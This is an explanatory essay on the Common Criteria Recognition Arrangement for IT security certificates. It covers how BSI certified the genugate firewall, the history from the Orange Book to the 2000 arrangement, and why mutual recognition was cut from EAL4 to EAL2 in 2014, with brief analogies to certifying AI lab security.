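# The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement and the limits of mutual recognition of security certifications

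## How a product security certificate is made, and what it means to recognise one

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is an agreement under which government bodies in different countries accept each other's security certificates for IT products. It dates from 2000, and its members revised it in 2014. The certificates are based on the Common Criteria (CC), an international standard also known as ISO/IEC 15408. Developers use the standard to state what their product protects, and evaluators use it to check that statement. Typical products are firewalls, operating systems, databases and smart cards.

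Without such an agreement, a company that sells one firewall to the German, Canadian and Japanese governments might have to put it through three evaluations and pay for each. Under the CCRA, all three governments can rely on a single evaluation, up to a certain depth of examination. The same duplication would arise if states began to certify AI lab security, meaning the protection of an AI developer's model weights, code and systems against theft and tampering. Each state would have to decide how much of another's examination to take on trust, a decision that depends on what the examination consists of, who carries it out and who pays.

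### From the security target to the certificate

On 23 February 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified version 11.0 of genugate, a firewall that controls traffic between networks such as an agency's internal network and the internet. In its public report, BSI (2026) names the parties involved. The German company genua developed the firewall and sponsored the certification, meaning it applied for the certificate and bears the cost. A private company, secuvera, was the evaluation laboratory (ITSEF in official texts), which examines the product. BSI was the certification body, which oversees the laboratories, reviews their work and issues the certificates. A country's laboratories, certification body and rules together make up its scheme.

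Vendors seek certification largely for market access. Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure often require a certificate before they use a security product, according to secuvera (2026).

The developer starts by writing a security target, which lists the assets the product protects, the threats to them, the functions that counter those threats and the evaluation tasks that will check the functions. It also defines what the laboratory will examine. Under the general part of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), everything else belongs to the product's environment, and the evaluators assume that the environment works as the security target requires.

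For genugate, the evaluation boundary is narrower than a buyer might expect. The physical version has two machines in series: a gateway, whose proxy programs filter the data passing between networks, and behind it a packet filter, which further protects the internal network. genua also sells a virtual version, consisting of only the gateway software, which runs on the customer's own hypervisor (the program that hosts virtual machines). The evaluation covered only the gateway's traffic-control software and supporting functions such as logging. It excluded the packet filter's software and all the hardware.

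Once the security target is written, the developer assembles evidence that the product meets it and gives the target and the evidence to the laboratory. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) bases its description of this sequence on the standard's text and interviews with 18 experts, ten of whom worked with the Common Criteria and eight with an aviation software standard. The laboratory checks the evidence against the security target, tests the product itself and searches for vulnerabilities.

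In genugate's case, secuvera repeated a sample of genua's tests together with the developer, ran further tests on its own premises that covered every security function, and analysed source code. It then tried to break in, acting as both insiders and outsiders, with physical access and over the network. The evaluators did not run every penetration test on every hardware model, and they ran none on the virtual version, because, according to BSI, the security functions do not depend on the platform. No attack succeeded, even at the highest strength that the standard defines, but this result assumes that the operator applies all the measures that genua prescribes. BSI had certified an earlier version in 2021, so the evaluators could reuse some results and concentrate on what had changed.

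The laboratory sends the certification body an evaluation technical report containing its verdict and the reasons for it. Customers cannot read this report. The sec-certs page *genugate firewall 11.0 p0* lists secuvera's report on the firewall, dated 9 February 2026, as confidential. The public gets a 26-page certification report by BSI, with the security target as an annex.

BSI supervises each evaluation so that different laboratories follow the same procedure, interpret the criteria in the same way and give comparable ratings, and it does a final check of comparability. The evaluation of genugate ended on 19 February and the certificate was issued four days later, so most of this supervision must have taken place during the laboratory's work. The certificate lasts five years and applies only to the exact version examined, set up as the guidance prescribes. During that time, genua must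 tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability that it or anyone else finds, and BSI may revoke the certificate.

The company genua pays for every stage of the certification. It pays its own staff to prepare the evidence, secuvera to carry out the evaluation under a commercial contract, and BSI fees governed by a federal regulation. Customers contribute only through the price of the firewall, and a foreign government that accepts the certificate contributes nothing.

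An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the developer chooses and pays the laboratory, although the official Common Criteria portal describes the laboratories as competent and independent. Ferreira and colleagues repeat a long-standing criticism that developers may look for an "easy" evaluation from a laboratory that charges less, works faster or examines the product less thoroughly. They do not count how often this happens. The main safeguard is the certification body, which does not compete for the developer's business and can refuse the certificate. A foreign state that relies on the certificate therefore relies on the certification body at least as much as on the laboratory.

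### What the assurance levels measure

How deeply the laboratory examines the product depends on the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), a package of evaluation tasks that the developer or buyer selects. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), a draft of the standard's fifth part, defines seven levels. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

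| Level | What the evaluator sees | How hard the evaluator tries to break the product |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as sold, its user guidance and a basic description of its functions and interfaces | Searches public sources for potential weaknesses and runs penetration tests |
| EAL2 | A basic design description and the developer's test results | Attacks of basic strength |
| EAL3 | A fuller design description and the controls that protect the development environment | Attacks of basic strength |
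| EAL4 | A modular design and the source code of the security functions, of which the evaluator studies a part | Attacks of "enhanced-basic" strength |
| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation, with fixed rules and meanings | Attacks of moderate strength |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security functions and a complete mapping of the source code | Attacks of high strength |
| EAL7 | A high-level design in mathematical notation, with formal proof that it corresponds to the specification | Attacks of high strength, after repeating all of the developer's tests |

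Attack strength here means the expertise, resources and time that an attack takes. Cost explains most of the steps between levels. EAL2 should demand little beyond good commercial practice, and ISO/IEC describe EAL4 as the highest level to which a developer can probably afford to bring an existing product line. From EAL5 upwards, the developer has to design the product with the evaluation in mind. EAL7 is practical only for products with a few tightly focused security functions, because nobody can carry out the formal analysis on a large and varied system.

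Developers can also add individual tasks from higher levels, which are marked with a plus sign. genugate is certified at EAL4+, and its additions include the vulnerability analysis normally required at EAL6 and EAL7, so secuvera had to attack it at high strength. secuvera still worked from the design documents required at EAL4.

None of this measures how secure a product is. The Indian government's scheme, Common Criteria India, tells applicants that a higher level means the product's claims have been verified more extensively, not necessarily that its security is better. A simple, well-built product at EAL2 can be harder to break than a large, complex one at EAL4.

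Evaluators also have to use judgement, more so in the deeper examinations, and two of them may judge differently. Ferreira and colleagues cite an instruction to determine whether the design is an "accurate and complete" realisation of the security requirements, which leaves much room for interpretation. One of their interviewees recalled concluding that source-code review was risky for vendors and expensive for laboratories, and that it gave too little confidence because nobody could tell whether evaluators did it consistently. Such differences are a nuisance for a single buyer but a serious difficulty for states that want to treat each other's certificates as equal, since the same level could stand for more work in one country than in another.

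### Narrow security targets and protection profiles

A buyer may learn very little from an evaluation at a high assurance level if the security target is narrow. The laboratory checks only the claims in that document, so a developer can leave out a weak component or assume that a threat won't arise, then have the rest examined in great depth. The Common Criteria warn buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties that the laboratory evaluated and the methods it used.

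genua's boundary also limits what the certificate covers, though nothing suggests that genua drew it to hide anything. BSI notes that a virtual firewall can only be as secure as its hypervisor, which is part of the environment that the evaluators took as given. BSI also did not rate the strength of the firewall's cryptographic algorithms, though it listed them and marked which ones reach its usual threshold. A customer who read only "EAL4+" on a brochure would not know about either limit.

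The standard addresses this with protection profiles. A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product, which a group of buyers or a technical community writes in advance. One for web browsers covers how the browser handles cookies, deletes stored data and isolates the process that displays pages. Developers who claim conformance can no longer choose their own list of functions, so a buyer can compare two conforming browsers against the same requirements. The genugate firewall conforms to no profile, so another firewall certified at EAL4+ may have passed an examination of quite different functions.

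The United States has gone furthest in this direction. Ferreira and colleagues report that, by the time of their interviews, the American scheme accepted only products that claimed strict conformance with an approved profile, and that the American profiles fixed the evaluation tasks instead of offering a choice of levels. The CCRA now has its own type of profile, the collaborative protection profile (cPP), which an international technical community writes with the arrangement's endorsement.

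However, a profile is useful to a buyer only if its assumptions match how the product will be used. Microsoft obtained EAL4+ certificates for several versions of Windows, including Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, under a profile that assumed every other system they communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security policy. An office computer connected to the internet does not meet that condition. Even if the evaluations were sound, a buyer would have been wrong to treat them as evidence about computers in ordinary use.

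### What a second state accepts

Recognition has a specific meaning in the CCRA. A member that recognises a certificate acknowledges that the evaluation and certification appear to have been done professionally and under the arrangement's rules, and it intends to give the certificate the same weight as its own. The acknowledgement is about how people in another country did their work. It is easy to hear more in it than that, because a government looking at a foreign certificate might want to know any of the following:

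- whether the laboratory and the certification body followed a sound process;
- whether the product does what its security target claims;
- whether the product is safe enough for a particular use, such as guarding a ministry's network.

A state that recognises a certificate accepts that the process behind it was sound. It has not tested the product or made its own finding on whether the product meets its claims, and it relies on the conclusion of the state that did. This distinction can be hard to see in practice, since a purchasing office that gives a German certificate the same weight as a domestic one will treat the German findings as settled. But those findings could turn out to be wrong, and the recognising state has not vouched for them.

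BSI states on the certificate that it is not an endorsement of the product by BSI or by "any other organisation that recognises or gives effect to this certificate", and excludes any warranty, express or implied, by any of them. So even the issuing state, whose officials have read the confidential report, declines to guarantee the product, and a state that recognises the certificate takes on no more responsibility for it.

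Whether a product is safe for a particular use is a separate decision, which the standard calls accreditation. Someone with authority approves the product for operation in its full setting, including its staff, buildings and procedures. Common Criteria places this decision outside the standard and treats the evaluation result as one input to it. BSI likewise leaves it to the user's own risk management. The user must meet every assumption about the environment, decide how soon attack methods will have advanced enough to require a new assessment, and decide whether to install security patches from genua that no laboratory has evaluated. Installing such a patch means the firewall is no longer the certified version, but not installing it may leave a known vulnerability unfixed.

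Recognition also has a ceiling, which may be lower than the level on the certificate. The genugate certificate carries two recognition marks. The mark for the SOG-IS agreement, a smaller arrangement among European states, covers the tasks up to EAL4. The CCRA mark covers only the tasks up to EAL2, plus the developer's procedures for fixing flaws. A Canadian or Japanese agency may count secuvera's source-code analysis in the firewall's favour, but the CCRA does not oblige it to. For this product, neither agreement covers the high-strength attacks, which were the most demanding part of the examination.

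The CCRA once covered higher assurance levels. When BSI (2012) certified version 7.0 of the same firewall, also at EAL4 with the same added vulnerability analysis, the CCRA mark on the certificate covered the tasks up to EAL4.

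## How states came to accept each other's certificates, 1983 to 2000

Thirteen countries agreed on that EAL4 limit in May 2000. Ten years earlier they had no shared scale for setting one, because the governments that evaluated security products used different criteria.

### The Orange Book, ITSEC and CTCPEC

The oldest of these criteria came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects those of its own government. In August 1983 its computer security centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It addressed a problem the US military already had by 1970. The Air Force's airlift command wanted to keep classified data on mainframes that people without a security clearance also used, but no commercial system could safely keep those people from the data. The Orange Book ranked products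 in classes from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for a formally verified design. In the C classes, users decided who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system itself had to enforce classification labels.

Government staff and federally funded research centres carried out the evaluations. Lipner (2015), who had reviewed the Orange Book before its publication, recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that evaluators and vendors often disagreed about what the criteria required. By the mid-1980s the evaluators insisted on design documents even for the lower classes, where the Orange Book asked for little. Vendors added staff or hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers. Lipner's yearly figures add up to only 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

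The NSA evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries created their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the European Commission published in 1991. In early 1993, Canada published the Canadian Trusted Computer Product Evaluation Criteria (CTCPEC), which combined the American and European approaches.

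The Orange Book specified both what an operating system must do and how to check it. Buyers could easily compare two products in the same class, but the criteria were hard to adapt to new types of product. ITSEC specified only the checking, on a scale from E1 to E6, and let developers state their own security functions. This made ITSEC flexible but made products harder to compare, according to *Common Criteria Certification*, a brochure from the UK IT Security Evaluation & Certification Scheme. Britain also left the examinations to competing commercial laboratories. The British scheme began in 1991 and had certified more than 230 products and systems by the time of the brochure, about a decade later. That total is only roughly comparable with the American one because it includes installed systems as well as products.

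A vendor that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic needed both an American and a European evaluation. Later prices give an idea of what the second evaluation cost. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, puts an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years.

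### The European agreements of 1997 and 1999

European governments were the first to turn shared criteria into a recognition agreement. In its *Council Recommendation of 7 April 1995* (95/144/EC), the Council of the European Union treated common criteria as a requirement for a single market in secure IT products. The Council asked member states to apply ITSEC for an initial two years and to negotiate mutual recognition of certificates, preferably at European or international level, according to CORDIS's summary, *Council recommendation on common information technology security evaluation criteria*. The recommendation did not bind member states or affect their national security rules, as the text on EU Monitor shows.

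The negotiations took place in the Senior Officials Group on Information Systems Security (SOG-IS), where national officials worked with the Commission. The group approved a first agreement on 26 November 1997, and it took effect in March 1998. Eleven countries signed: Finland, France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* describes the agreement's scope as general recognition of ITSEC certificates, with no upper limit on the evaluation level.

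Version 2 extended the agreement to Common Criteria certificates in April 1999. Italy joined, but Portugal and Switzerland are not on BSI's list of signatories. The new text, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (1999), also sets no maximum assurance level. In practice, ten countries recognised German, French and British certificates up to EAL7 until 2009. Members replaced the agreement with a more cautious version in 2010.

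This was a generous commitment, given how little the members had to check. A certification body that wanted to join had to let experts from an existing member follow its certification of one product at E2, E3, EAL3 or EAL4. Members could therefore end up recognising a body's EAL7 certificates without having watched it work above EAL4. The first bodies did not have to pass this test, because no body had yet been admitted that could carry it out. The agreement's management committee instead reviewed their documents and admitted them unanimously, on the basis of their "reputation and known experience".

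### One standard and the arrangement of 1998

By then, the agencies behind the European and North American criteria had merged them. Seven agencies began the work in June 1993: the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from the United States, and one each from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. According to NIST's November 1998 bulletin on the Common Criteria, they wrote one catalogue of security functions and another of evaluation tasks, so that developers could describe new types of product, as under ITSEC. Protection profiles let buyers compare products, as the Orange Book had done for operating systems. The agencies also designed the assurance levels so that older results would keep some value. EAL2 to EAL7 roughly match the Orange Book's classes C2 to A1, though NIST warned that no exact mapping exists.

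The first version of the Common Criteria appeared in January 1996. After trial evaluations and a public review, the agencies finished version 2.0 in the spring of 1998, and it became an ISO standard in 1999. In April 1996, without any recognition agreement, NIST had already advised that products evaluated at a low level under the American, Canadian or European criteria were acceptable for general use where the threat was low. It acknowledged that it was hard to show that the criteria were fully equivalent, but considered them similar enough for this purpose.

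On 5 October 1998 six of the seven agencies signed the first recognition arrangement based on the Common Criteria, on behalf of Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Troy, in *Common Criteria News*, the Dutch agency held off because its evaluation programme was not yet in place. Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) reports that officials at the signing promised developers that they would no longer need evaluations in one country after another. The officials already had an example in Oracle7, a database from the American company Oracle and the first commercial product certified under the Common Criteria. A British laboratory had evaluated it, and its users included the US Air Mobility Command, the successor to the airlift command whose needs had helped bring about the Orange Book.

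More than five years had passed since the merger began, even though each agency involved already ran an evaluation programme or was building one. States that wanted to recognise each other's certification of AI labs would start with less, unless they adopted an existing standard.

### Members that issue and members that only accept

Australia and New Zealand had applied by the time of the signing in 1998 and joined soon afterwards. Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain signed on 23 May 2000, bringing the total to thirteen nations (NSA, *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations*, 2000). The text that took effect that day is the original CCRA (Common Criteria, 2000).

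At that point none of the six newcomers had a certification body that could issue certificates under the CCRA. The arrangement distinguishes members that issue certificates, officially "certificate authorising participants", from members that only accept them, the "certificate consuming participants". An accepting member must have an interest in using certified products, but it does not need laboratories or a certification body. The Netherlands, which had held back in 1998 because it had no evaluation programme, could now join without one. Accepting members had no certificates of their own for others to recognise, but they gained a supply of evaluated products that they did not have to examine themselves. Each country also had one vote on the CCRA's management committee, whether or not it issued certificates.

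The CCRA has no binding force in national or international law, and its members agreed not to try to enforce it in any court. If talks fail to settle a disagreement, a member may refuse to recognise the certificates in question and notify the others. A member may also leave the arrangement simply by writing to the others.

Another reason for separating the two roles was that the drafters considered the decision to recognise foreign certificates "specific to government", although they accepted that a non-governmental body might certify products competently. Every signatory therefore had to be a government body, but the certification body it sponsored could in principle be private.

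Two members that accepted certificates but did not issue them wanted to start doing so, and their enquiries raised the question of whether a country could have several certification bodies or a purely commercial one. The CCRA Management Committee's *Multiple CBs within one country / Commercial CBs* (2006) concedes that some clauses would permit both, but excludes them as contrary to the arrangement's intent. The committee doubted that a commercial body could stay free of influence from people with a financial interest in the result, or provide as much oversight as a government body. It was also concerned about confidentiality, competence in licensing laboratories and participation in the checks that members make on each other. More broadly, it argued that the CCRA depends on trust between government organisations and that compliance with standards is not enough.

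The committee cited no commercial certification body that had failed, but its concern about money is reasonable because such a body would compete for developers' business, as the laboratories it supervises already do. On the same day, the committee also decided that a country must spend two years as an accepting member before it can apply to issue certificates (CCRA Management Committee, *Time criteria required to transfer from a Certificate Consuming Participant*, 2006).

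### Why recognition stopped at EAL4

The CCRA of 2000 covers the evaluation tasks required for EAL1 to EAL4 and does not explain why it stops there. The most likely reason is that evaluators had no common method for the higher levels. The Common Criteria set out what an evaluator must do to gain assurance, but not how to do it. The agencies wrote a companion document to cover this, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999), which has a chapter of instructions for each level from EAL1 to EAL4 and none for EAL5 to EAL7. The CCRA requires evaluators to use this methodology if their results are to be recognised, and the American government page *CC Documentation* calls it the basis on which members agreed to recognise each other's results. At EAL5, each country would have had to work out part of the procedure itself, and a foreign government would have had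 little basis for comparing the results.

However, the missing instructions can't fully explain the ceiling, because the European agreement of 1999 relied on the same methodology, alongside an older manual for ITSEC, and had no ceiling. According to the British brochure, certificates from the United Kingdom were recognised in all the partner countries at EAL1 to EAL4, but only in Europe at EAL5 to EAL7. (The brochure doesn't list Germany for the higher levels, although BSI writes that it recognised British certificates up to EAL7.) The agencies that agreed on the ceiling had also helped to write the methodology, so the lack of instructions above EAL4 may partly reflect how far they wanted recognition to go.

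Each member could decide for itself whether to recognise assurance above EAL4. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that members recognised the results of an EAL5 certificate only up to EAL4. A government that needed more could make a separate agreement with the issuing state, and the drafters expected this for some sensitive government systems. The members could raise the EAL4 limit at any time by unanimous agreement. Even within that limit, a member could refuse to recognise a certificate if it was considering the product for protecting classified information, but only for that use.

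### The agencies that signed

Much of the trust behind the CCRA was between intelligence and security agencies, especially among the members that issued certificates.

| Country | Signatory in May 2000 | Type of body | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Defence Signals Directorate | Signals intelligence | Issuing |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau | Signals intelligence | Issuing, jointly with Australia |
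| Canada | Communications Security Establishment | Signals intelligence | Issuing |
| United Kingdom | Communications-Electronics Security Group; Department of Trade and Industry | Security arm of the signals intelligence agency; civilian ministry | Issuing |
| United States | NSA; NIST | Signals intelligence; civilian standards institute | Issuing |
| France | Central Service for Information Systems Security | Information security agency | Issuing |
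| Germany | BSI | Information security agency | Issuing |
| Italy | National Security Authority, in the prime minister's office | Security authority | Accepting |
| Norway | Defence Command, security division | Military | Accepting |
| Finland | Ministry of Finance | Civilian ministry | Accepting |
| Greece | Ministry of the Interior | Civilian ministry | Accepting |
| Netherlands | Ministry of the Interior | Civilian ministry | Accepting |
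| Spain | Ministry of Public Administrations | Civilian ministry | Accepting |

A signals intelligence agency or its security arm signed for five of the seven issuing countries. These five had shared intercepted communications since the early Cold War, so their agencies were used to handling each other's secrets. Work on the standard had brought the French, German and Dutch agencies into a similar working relationship. According to NIST's bulletin, that work created "an environment of mutual respect", and this respect was as necessary to the 1998 arrangement as the standard itself. Familiarity mattered because evaluations depend heavily on judgement, as the CCRA's drafters admitted.

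Intelligence ties do not explain how high an assurance level states would accept. Britain's partners in signals intelligence committed to accepting its certificates only up to EAL4, while Greece and Spain accepted them up to EAL7. The CCRA allowed separate agreements, and the intelligence partners may have had some for their most sensitive systems.

These agencies also had a conflict of interest. The laboratory's confidential report to the certification body lists any exploitable vulnerabilities. Britain's certification body belonged to an organisation whose parent agency intercepted foreign communications and could have used such flaws. British policy required the developer to fix any exploitable flaw before the certification body issued the certificate. Other members had no routine way to check this, because the CCRA entitled them to the certificate and the public report but not to the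 laboratory's findings. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, later named the growing militarisation of cyberspace among the obstacles to making the Common Criteria a global standard.

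## The 2014 arrangement: why recognition fell from EAL4 to EAL2

The EAL4 limit lasted fourteen years. On 8 September 2014 the CCRA's members, by then 26 countries, replaced the 2000 text with one that limits recognition to EAL2 for most products. Developers can still pay for a deeper evaluation, and a foreign government may still choose to rely on it, but the CCRA no longer commits members to do so.

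### What Article 2 requires

The new limit is in Article 2, whose wording appears in the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* (2025). Members recognise certificates that claim compliance with evaluation tasks from one of two sources:

- a collaborative protection profile (cPP), which an international technical community has developed and maintains under Annex K with the Management Committee's endorsement, and whose tasks come from the levels up to EAL4, plus flaw remediation;
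- EAL1 or EAL2, plus flaw remediation.

Flaw remediation means the developer's procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting the flaws. None of the seven levels includes it, so Article 2 has to list it separately.

According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, members should treat a certificate at EAL3 or above that follows no cPP as equivalent to a lower level. For an EAL4 firewall certified without a cPP, a foreign government therefore accepts the review of the basic design and the results of basic attacks, but not necessarily the study of the source code or the results of stronger attacks.

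Under Annex K, a cPP may draw on nothing above EAL4, and the technical community must justify any task it takes from above EAL2 and show that different schemes can reproduce it. To require a study of source code, for example, the community would have to show that laboratories in Japan and Turkey could carry out the study in the same way and reach the same verdict. The 2012 plan for the new arrangement already required this reproducibility. Rasma Mozuraite Araby, an evaluator at atsec, which runs evaluation laboratories, wrote in the company's *The Price to Pay* (2012) that meeting the requirement might be possible "(theoretically)".

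Developers also have to use a cPP unchanged. BSI describes the CCRA as covering certificates based on a cPP "used strictly as envisaged", and the 2012 plan ruled out certificates that added security functions or deeper examination to the profile. This makes certified products easy to compare, but developers can't use the same recognised certificate to prove more than the profile requires.

### From American profiles to a vote of 26 countries

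The move away from assurance levels began in the United States. The American scheme belongs to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and NIST founded in 1997 and the NSA later managed alone. Vendors had a strong reason to use it. From July 2002, as GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) explains, federal policy required evaluated products in national security systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence work. (GAO is the audit office of the US Congress.)

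At first NIAP pushed vendors towards higher levels. In September 2007 it announced that in the coming fiscal year it would accept products that conformed to an American government profile or aimed for EAL4 or above, so a vendor whose product fitted no profile had to aim for at least EAL4. Competition also pushed levels up. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through evaluations, describes an "arms race" in which vendors matched or exceeded their competitors' levels until they reached EAL4+, the highest that other countries would recognise. Buyers then came to expect that level.

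Less than two years later, in June 2009, *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon* (Carothers, 2009) described NIAP's coming changes to the American scheme, including the end of its "medium robustness" profiles. NIAP went on to write profiles without assurance levels. According to Corsec, the evaluation tasks in these profiles mostly resemble those of EAL1 but come with detailed instructions for testing each type of product. By about 2012 NIAP had stopped certifying products against the levels.

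Vendors wanted the other members to move in the same direction, but with profiles that industry helped to write. An industry paper of June 2011, *Common Criteria: Embrace, Reform, Extend*, proposed technical communities for twelve kinds of product, from routers to smart cards. It argued that vendors had used their own security targets to set very specific limits on what a laboratory examined, and that this had eroded mutual recognition. If a community wrote the requirements instead, the paper said, any laboratory could test against them and be reasonably certain of reaching the same result as another.

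The members took up the idea in Paris on 17 September 2012, when their Management Committee agreed on a vision statement. According to its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all members supported the concept of cPPs, but two nations, which the committee did not name, opposed limiting recognition to EAL2 where no cPP exists. The committee published the statement anyway and planned workshops to reach full consensus. Either nation could have blocked the reform, because the Common Criteria arrangement of 2000 required all members to agree to and sign any change to its terms.

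Eight countries edited the new text: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. They produced 17 versions, and between 10 and 14 countries took part in the regular meetings, according to Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*. All 26 countries agreed in principle in September 2013, then spent most of a year on domestic legal reviews. The final text kept the EAL2 limit, so the two objectors must have given way. At the ratification, the committee's chair, Dag Ströman, emphasised that support was unanimous and did not mention the earlier objection.

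The members protected vendors that had already spent money under the old rules. They continued to recognise existing certificates up to EAL4, as well as certificates for products whose certification had begun before the new text was approved. For another 36 months, until 8 September 2017, they also recognised re-certifications and maintenance addenda (documents that extend a certificate to a slightly changed version) under the old rules.

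### One firewall under both rules

BSI certified the genugate firewall at EAL4+ both before and after the 2014 change. In 2012, a Canadian agency considering version 7.0 could treat the German evaluation of its source code as if a Canadian laboratory had done it. This remained true under the new arrangement because members still recognised certificates issued before September 2014.

Old certificates have also lost importance because they now expire. In 2017 the members decided to limit a certificate's validity to five years, and from June 2019 the portal moved older ones to an archive. A certificate from 2012 was well past that age by then, so customers who wanted a currently certified genugate needed a newer version, such as version 11.0. Its evaluation was no shallower than before, but the other members had committed themselves to recognising it only up to EAL2.

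A cPP might not have helped genua, the firewall's developer. A cPP for firewalls has existed since February 2015, but its 2018 version covers "stateful traffic filter firewalls", which track connections and decide which traffic to let through. The evaluated part of genugate relies on proxy programs that filter the data itself, so the profile may not fit. If it did, genua could get full recognition for a standard examination, but it would have to leave the high-strength attacks and any function outside the profile off that certificate. A certificate for the deeper examination would get only partial recognition.

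### Why the members lowered the limit

The September 2014 announcement on the Common Criteria Portal states that the reform aimed for evaluation results that are "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective". Two explanations for the lower limit, that deep evaluations were hard to reproduce and that they cost too much, follow directly from this phrase. A third, that some members did not trust others' certificates, comes from outside the committee.

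Officials and vendors both complained about results that could not be reproduced. In Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*, American officials say they dropped the assurance levels partly because the levels were so subjective that two laboratories could evaluate the same product and get "vastly different results", depending on what they decided to measure. The 2011 industry paper also lists inconsistent results between laboratories among the most frequent criticisms. Neither source gives figures or describes a product that two laboratories judged differently, so it is hard to tell how large the problem was. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, point out that the Common Criteria framework does not provide for monitoring how certification works in practice, which may be one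 reason for the lack of figures.

Federal News Network cites a 2004 industry report that put the price of certifying a single product at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and adds that companies routinely waited years. NIAP's *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation* lists an Alcatel-Lucent firewall whose EAL4 evaluation began in June 2008. The plan allowed nine months, but the estimate had already slipped by three. NIAP's director, Janine Pedersen, said in 2014 that work under the assurance levels had become "much more of a paperwork exercise than actually testing the product". The new profiles' only major success by then was NIAP's evaluation of two Samsung phones, the Galaxy S4 and S5, which it finished before they went on sale.

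Evaluations at a lower level can still be slow. On the same NIAP list, AppDetective Pro had begun an EAL2 evaluation in March 2007, and NIAP expected it to finish in February 2009, almost two years later. Nor did anyone know what benefit the extra money for a higher level brought. Vendors, laboratories and agencies told GAO that evaluations uncovered flaws and improved development, but GAO found that NIAP had never measured how effective the evaluations were.

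Cost alone also doesn't explain why members had to limit *recognition*, since a government that wanted cheaper products could have asked for EAL2 under the old rules. The arms race Corsec described may explain it. If vendors aim for the highest level that other countries recognise, lowering that level removes much of their reason to go higher. Araby expected the change to raise costs for some buyers. A government that needed more than EAL2, or more than the relevant cPP offered, could no longer share the cost with other countries, and a vendor might have to repeat the same evaluation in several of them, which the CCRA was meant to prevent.

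The evidence for distrust between members is much weaker. Gerald Krummeck, the head of atsec's German laboratory, wrote in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* that apparently "some nations concluded that they cannot trust other nation's certificates" at the levels they had accepted before. He was interpreting the vision statement, and he named neither the countries nor a source. atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) is also weak evidence of what governments thought of each other, because it reports the views of vendors. They complain that national schemes are not treated as equal, despite promises that they would be. They expected only the American rules to be acceptable, which influenced where they sought certification.

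The CCRA's growth still makes distrust among members a plausible reason for the change. In May 2000 seven countries issued certificates, and most of their agencies had written the standard together or shared intelligence for decades. By August 2013, when India gained the right to issue certificates, there were 17 issuing schemes. Helmut Kurth, also of atsec, argued in atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) that the CCRA had never specified how competent schemes and laboratories must be and lacked proper procedures for overseeing them. But the EAL2 limit applies to old and new members alike. The CCRA no longer commits even Germany and France to recognizing each other's EAL4 certificates, though a separate European agreement still covers these.

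Of the three explanations, reproducibility fits the text best, because Annex K makes it the condition for going above EAL2. If cost had been the only concern, the members could have set a limit on price or duration, or a flat limit at EAL2. Cost probably explains more of the pressure for reform, especially from vendors and the American scheme. Distrust is hard to separate from reproducibility, because a government can accept a result that depends on an evaluator's judgement if it trusts the evaluator. Such trust was easier with seven issuing countries than with 17.

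### Judgement and checklists

Krummeck's main objection was to the idea of reproducibility behind the reform. He argued that products of the same type differ so much that no checklist can anticipate everything an evaluator should look at. An evaluation that consists only of a checklist has, in his view, "no value at all". He compared evaluators to doctors and judges. A patient can accept a doctor who uses a checklist to avoid forgetting a step, but should leave one who can diagnose only the diseases on the list. Two judges may decide the same case differently, and a higher court can then review their written reasons. Krummeck wanted evaluation to rely similarly on experienced evaluators, supervision that removes the bad ones, and reports that show how the laboratory reached its verdict.

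Two readers replied. The first, whom Krummeck addresses as Dan, agreed that a checklist was the wrong way to make evaluations repeatable. Dan thought it would be better for laboratories to document their test plans and procedures, because another organisation could then run the same tests on the same product and should get the same results. Krummeck accepted this, but worried that the members were lowering assurance on the basis of a very narrow definition of repeatability and would lose the value that an evaluator's experience adds.

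The second reader, who was anonymous, thought Krummeck had ignored the reason for the change. Evaluations took so long and cost so much that laboratories ended up examining products that vendors no longer sold or supported. This is a fair point, and Krummeck did not answer it in the post. The reader also argued that the new approach left vulnerability analysis intact, and that some subjectivity is acceptable there. That argument is harder to accept for products without a cPP, because evaluators test them against weaker attacks at EAL2 than at EAL4.

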